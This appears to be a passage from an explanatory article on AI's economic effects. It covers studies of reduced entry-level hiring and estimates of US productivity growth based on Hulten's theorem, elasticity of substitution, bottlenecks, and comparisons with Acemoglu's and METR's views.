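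Some outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and the study's framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. Anthropic published the study shortly before an expected stock-market listing, when it had an interest in showing how much work its product can do.

A month later, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews at 58 of the company's clients in the United States, which described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Two-thirds were hiring less because of AI, nine had cut back on outsourcing, and two had eliminated positions and laid people off, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

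Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, only 7% directly benefited employees, while 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Some workers hid their time savings for that reason. One executive found that staff did not want to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they hoped to spend the time walking their dogs.

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure does not apply to employers in general. Neither workplace study tests the education gradient, since neither compares time savings on tasks that need different amounts of schooling. The fall in junior hiring concerns experience more than education, because a junior engineer may have the same degree as a senior one. Junior hiring could fall even where AI helps beginners most, if a company can then get the same work done with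 fewer of them.

Wider employment data show a similar split by age. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, whose workers tend to be more educated and better paid. But they found tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, TechInformed reported. The drop since 2022 was 14%, according to the newsletter *The Entry Point Is Closing*, but it was barely statistically significant and did not appear among workers over 25. In July, McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market overall, according to Fortune (2026).

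In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed records from ADP, a large US payroll company. The first version of their study found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work. The economists identified these occupations using Anthropic's usage data. Since the automated share of Claude conversations barely varies with education, more demanding work may offer young people little protection.

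## What would it mean for economic growth?

If people finish their work faster, labor productivity should rise across the economy. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, which would double the recent rate. In January, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation under different assumptions and got estimates from 0.6 to 2.6 points, a range that has little to do with the education gradient.

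### From speedups to a growth rate

Both studies use Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Under this theorem, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's share of the economy.

Anthropic applies the theorem to O*NET tasks. It takes the natural logarithm of a task's speedup and multiplies it by the share of working time that people in the occupation spend on the task. Claude estimates these shares too, such as 23% of a programmer's time for writing and maintaining code and 15% for analyzing and rewriting programs. Anthropic then multiplies the result by the occupation's share of all US wages, using government data from May 2024. Tasks that don't appear in the Claude data count as zero. The sum over all tasks is the total gain, which Anthropic spreads over ten years.

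Suppose a task makes up 10% of a job and AI speeds it up 12x, the January figure for college-level work. That speedup contributes 0.10 × ln 12 = 0.249 to the occupation's productivity. A 9x speedup, the figure for high-school-level work, contributes 0.220. If the occupation earns 2% of all wages, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.50% with the 12x speedup and 0.44% with the 9x speedup.

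The gradient therefore adds 0.029 in this example. Speeding up another tenth of the job by 9x would add 0.220, more than seven times as much. For the same reason, lowering the speedup of every task in the calculation from 12x to 9x would reduce an estimate of 1.8 points only to about 1.6.

Education matters more through the wage weights, which count an hour of a lawyer's time for more than an hour of a cook's. People also bring Claude more of a lawyer's tasks than of a cook's. Software developers account for 19% of the gain in the November study, followed by general and operations managers with about 6% and market research and marketing specialists with 5%. Restaurants, construction, retail and healthcare delivery contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the data.

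### What the 1.8 points assume

US labor productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019 and by 2.1% a year since 1947. To estimate that AI could add another 1.8 percentage points a year, Anthropic assumes that within ten years the whole economy uses Claude or similar systems for every task in the data. It also assumes that neither the models nor people's skill in using them improves in that time, and that companies invest more as AI makes work more productive. Anthropic presents the result as an exercise based on current use, not a forecast.

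The estimate depends on a fairly small part of the economy's work. At 1.8 points a year, the gain adds up to about 18% over ten years. With a typical speedup of 5x, whose logarithm is 1.61, that corresponds to speeding up about 11% of working time, weighted by wages.

Deciding how much work to include is difficult because the January sample was ten times larger than November's, so many more rare tasks passed the privacy threshold of 15 conversations. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations and again got 1.8 points. But a footnote explains that they chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result, so the match on Claude.ai doesn't independently confirm it. The API data also gave 1.8 points, which is slightly better evidence, although API speedups are higher but cover fewer kinds of work, and these differences happened to cancel out.

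Without the cutoff, the estimate rises to about 5 points a year. Accepting that figure means assuming that 15 conversations in a million are enough to show that AI speeds up a task everywhere in the economy. A cutoff of 200 is more cautious but also arbitrary, and it changes the result far more than the education gradient does.

### Failures and bottlenecks

Appel and colleagues made two main adjustments to the 1.8 points. One discounts the estimate for Claude's success rate. They justify this by imagining that a task consists of smaller parts and that workers use AI only for the parts it does well. On Claude.ai, where about two-thirds of conversations succeed, this lowers the estimate by about a third.

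The other adjustment accounts for bottlenecks. A teacher can prepare lessons faster with AI but still has to teach the same hours, and a home inspector who writes reports faster still has to drive to each house. How much this limits the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the gain from those it does, while above 1, workers can gain more by concentrating on what AI does best. Hulten's theorem, as Anthropic uses it, corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

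| Extra productivity growth, points a year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (elasticity 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for failure | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bottlenecks and failure | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy substitution (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

For elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5 without the failure adjustment, Appel and colleagues give only ranges, 0.7 to 0.9 and 2.2 to 2.6. They say the API estimate reacts more strongly to the elasticity, so the table lists the API at the low end of the first range and the high end of the second. API use is concentrated in fewer tasks, so bottlenecks reduce its gains more and easy substitution increases them more.

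Even an extra 1.0 percentage point a year for a decade would bring US productivity growth back to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

### One job under three assumptions

To include bottlenecks, Appel and colleagues combine the speedups within each occupation using this formula, where σ is the elasticity:

speedup of the job = (sum of time share × task speedup^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

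At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the logarithmic average used in the baseline. The table shows the formula's results for a job in which AI speeds up only half the work.

| Elasticity | Half the job 12x faster | Half the job 9x faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.85x | 1.80x |
| 1 | 3.46x | 3.00x |
| 1.5 | 4.45x | 3.65x |

For an eight-hour day, the first row means that four hours of work shrink to 20 minutes and the other four stay the same, so the day's work takes 4 hours and 20 minutes, a speedup of 1.85x. Even an infinite speedup of the first four hours could not take the whole job past 2x. The gradient almost disappears here, since speeding up those hours 12x instead of 9x makes the whole job only 3% faster. At an elasticity of 1.5, the difference is 22%. Whether AI's larger speedup of demanding work matters for growth therefore depends on what else the people who do that work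 have to do.

An elasticity of 0.5 is an extreme assumption in this formula, though it sounds moderate, because the formula keeps the hours spent on each task fixed. Under that assumption, a teacher who plans lessons 12 times faster still plans for four hours a day and produces 12 times as many plans, most of them useless without more classes to teach. A real teacher would plan for less time and spend the time saved on something else.

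In a draft note, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, uses a formula that assumes workers divide their time to get the most output. With his formula, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the example job a speedup of 2.41x. The speedup falls to 1.85x only if the elasticity is zero, meaning that the worker must do the two kinds of task in fixed proportions. The estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 points are therefore close to a worst case for bottlenecks within jobs. If workers can move their time around, the same elasticity would give a result between those estimates and 1.8 points.

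### Can Hulten's theorem handle speedups this large?

Cunningham's main objection is that Hulten's theorem is reliable for small improvements, and a time saving of 80% is not small. In his examples, the elasticity matters much more when the speedup is large. If AI makes half of someone's work 1.1 times as fast, output rises by 4.8% with an elasticity of zero and by 5.0% with an elasticity of 2. If AI instead makes a tenth of the work 5 times as fast, output rises by 8.7% with an elasticity of zero, 17.5% with an elasticity of 1 and 40% with an elasticity of 2.

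Anthropic's November estimate therefore relies on people continuing to spend the same share of their time on each task after it becomes five times faster. The alternative elasticities in the January report partly address this objection, but Anthropic did not measure which one is right. Cunningham notes that researchers could infer the elasticity by observing how people divide their time before and after they start using AI. He doubts that a single elasticity would work for very large speedups, because people may respond differently to the first halving of the time a task takes than to the fourth.

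He guesses that the elasticity is high, because AI mostly speeds up tasks he would not otherwise have spent time on, such as literature reviews and fact checks.

### Old weights and new speedups

To show why choosing weights is difficult, Cunningham imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spend almost nothing on gold today, so weighting by today's spending makes the invention look almost worthless. If they then start spending 1% of their income on gold, everything they buy would have cost about twice their income at the old price, so they appear twice as rich. The true benefit lies between these two estimates.

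Anthropic's weights reflect how people divided their time before AI. According to METR's ordering of uplift measures, using these weights should make Anthropic's 1.8-point estimate too low.

According to Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI (*Brief #11*), METR nevertheless suspects that the estimate is too high. Anthropic takes the speedup on memos that people bring to Claude and applies it to every memo they write, including those that take two minutes by hand.

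Windfall Trust finds this only partly convincing. O*NET tasks are already narrow, and a chatbot can often translate or write a whole document, so there may be less variation within a task than METR supposes. The newsletter also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about how people value different amounts of work. METR's economists accept that the assumptions are simplified but say their main conclusion holds under broader ones.

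Researchers could investigate this disagreement by timing how long people take to write a random sample of their work memos, with and without AI. This would show whether the speedup on memos brought to Claude is typical.

### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of the same theorem to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The version published in 2025 has the same figure. Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital together, so it excludes growth that comes from giving workers more equipment. By that measure, the November study's result is 1.1% a year, or about 11% over the decade, more than 16 times Acemoglu's estimate.

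Because the methods are so similar, most of the difference must come from how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. Acemoglu took both from estimates available at the time. Anthropic's speedups are much larger than those in earlier randomized trials, and its overall estimate is toward the upper end of the recent estimates it uses for comparison.

Acemoglu also thought that even 0.66% could be too high. He argued that early evidence about AI came from easy-to-learn tasks, while some of the later gains would have to come from hard-to-learn tasks, where he expected smaller savings. In those tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from.

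Anthropic's speedups are larger for work that demands more education, but this does not show whether Acemoglu was right about hard-to-learn work, because Anthropic has not sorted its tasks by how easily someone can check the result. Needing more education is not the same as being hard to learn in his sense. Fixing a software bug takes a lot of training, yet a programmer can run the program to see whether it works. Calming an upset child at a daycare center takes less schooling but has no such test. Acemoglu's assumption about the overall size of the savings looks more out of date, given how much models have improved since 2024.

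### Better models and slower organizations

Anthropic gave several reasons in November why its figure could be too low. The most obvious is that models improve, which can raise speedups and success rates and extend AI to more tasks. The failure adjustment, for example, would disappear if Claude always succeeded. All the data also predate the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Appel and colleagues note that on METR's software tests, Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of about 5 hours with a 50% success rate, compared with 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5.

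The calculation also counts only the time saved on existing tasks. Electricity and computers brought their largest gains after companies reorganized production around them, and Anthropic expects that AI could follow the same pattern. A software company might change how it runs meetings and code reviews so that it can release features as quickly as AI helps write them. AI could also speed up scientific research, which would raise growth in ways that a list of office tasks doesn't capture.

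Reorganization takes time, however. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on the capabilities of the models. Their argument is compatible with a large eventual gain and mainly challenges the assumption that it would take ten years. If the same 18% gain took 20 years, it would add 0.9 points a year.

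### What the productivity figures show so far

Adding 1.8 points to the average growth rate since 2019 would give 3.6% a year. US productivity also grew at an annualized 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which reports official data, but the match is a coincidence. Annualized quarterly rates vary widely, and the rate for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

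Productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This equals the average since 1947, so there is no sign yet of growth doubling. It is lower than the 2.9% that Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported for the year to the first quarter, based on preliminary data.

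Some of the growth may still come from AI. In August, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) listed early effects of AI as one possible cause of the sustained rise in productivity, along with other efficiency gains and better use of existing workers. The national figures cannot show how much each contributed.

The AI boom also adds to growth separately from time savings, because building a data center counts toward GDP before anyone uses it. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes part of this to spending on AI infrastructure. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%, though chip imports offset some of the effect.

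Gains near the lower end of Anthropic's range would be hard to detect for several years. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. That revision is a third of the 0.6 percentage points a year that Appel and colleagues estimate after allowing for failure and bottlenecks. The effect would be smaller while many workplaces don't yet use AI.
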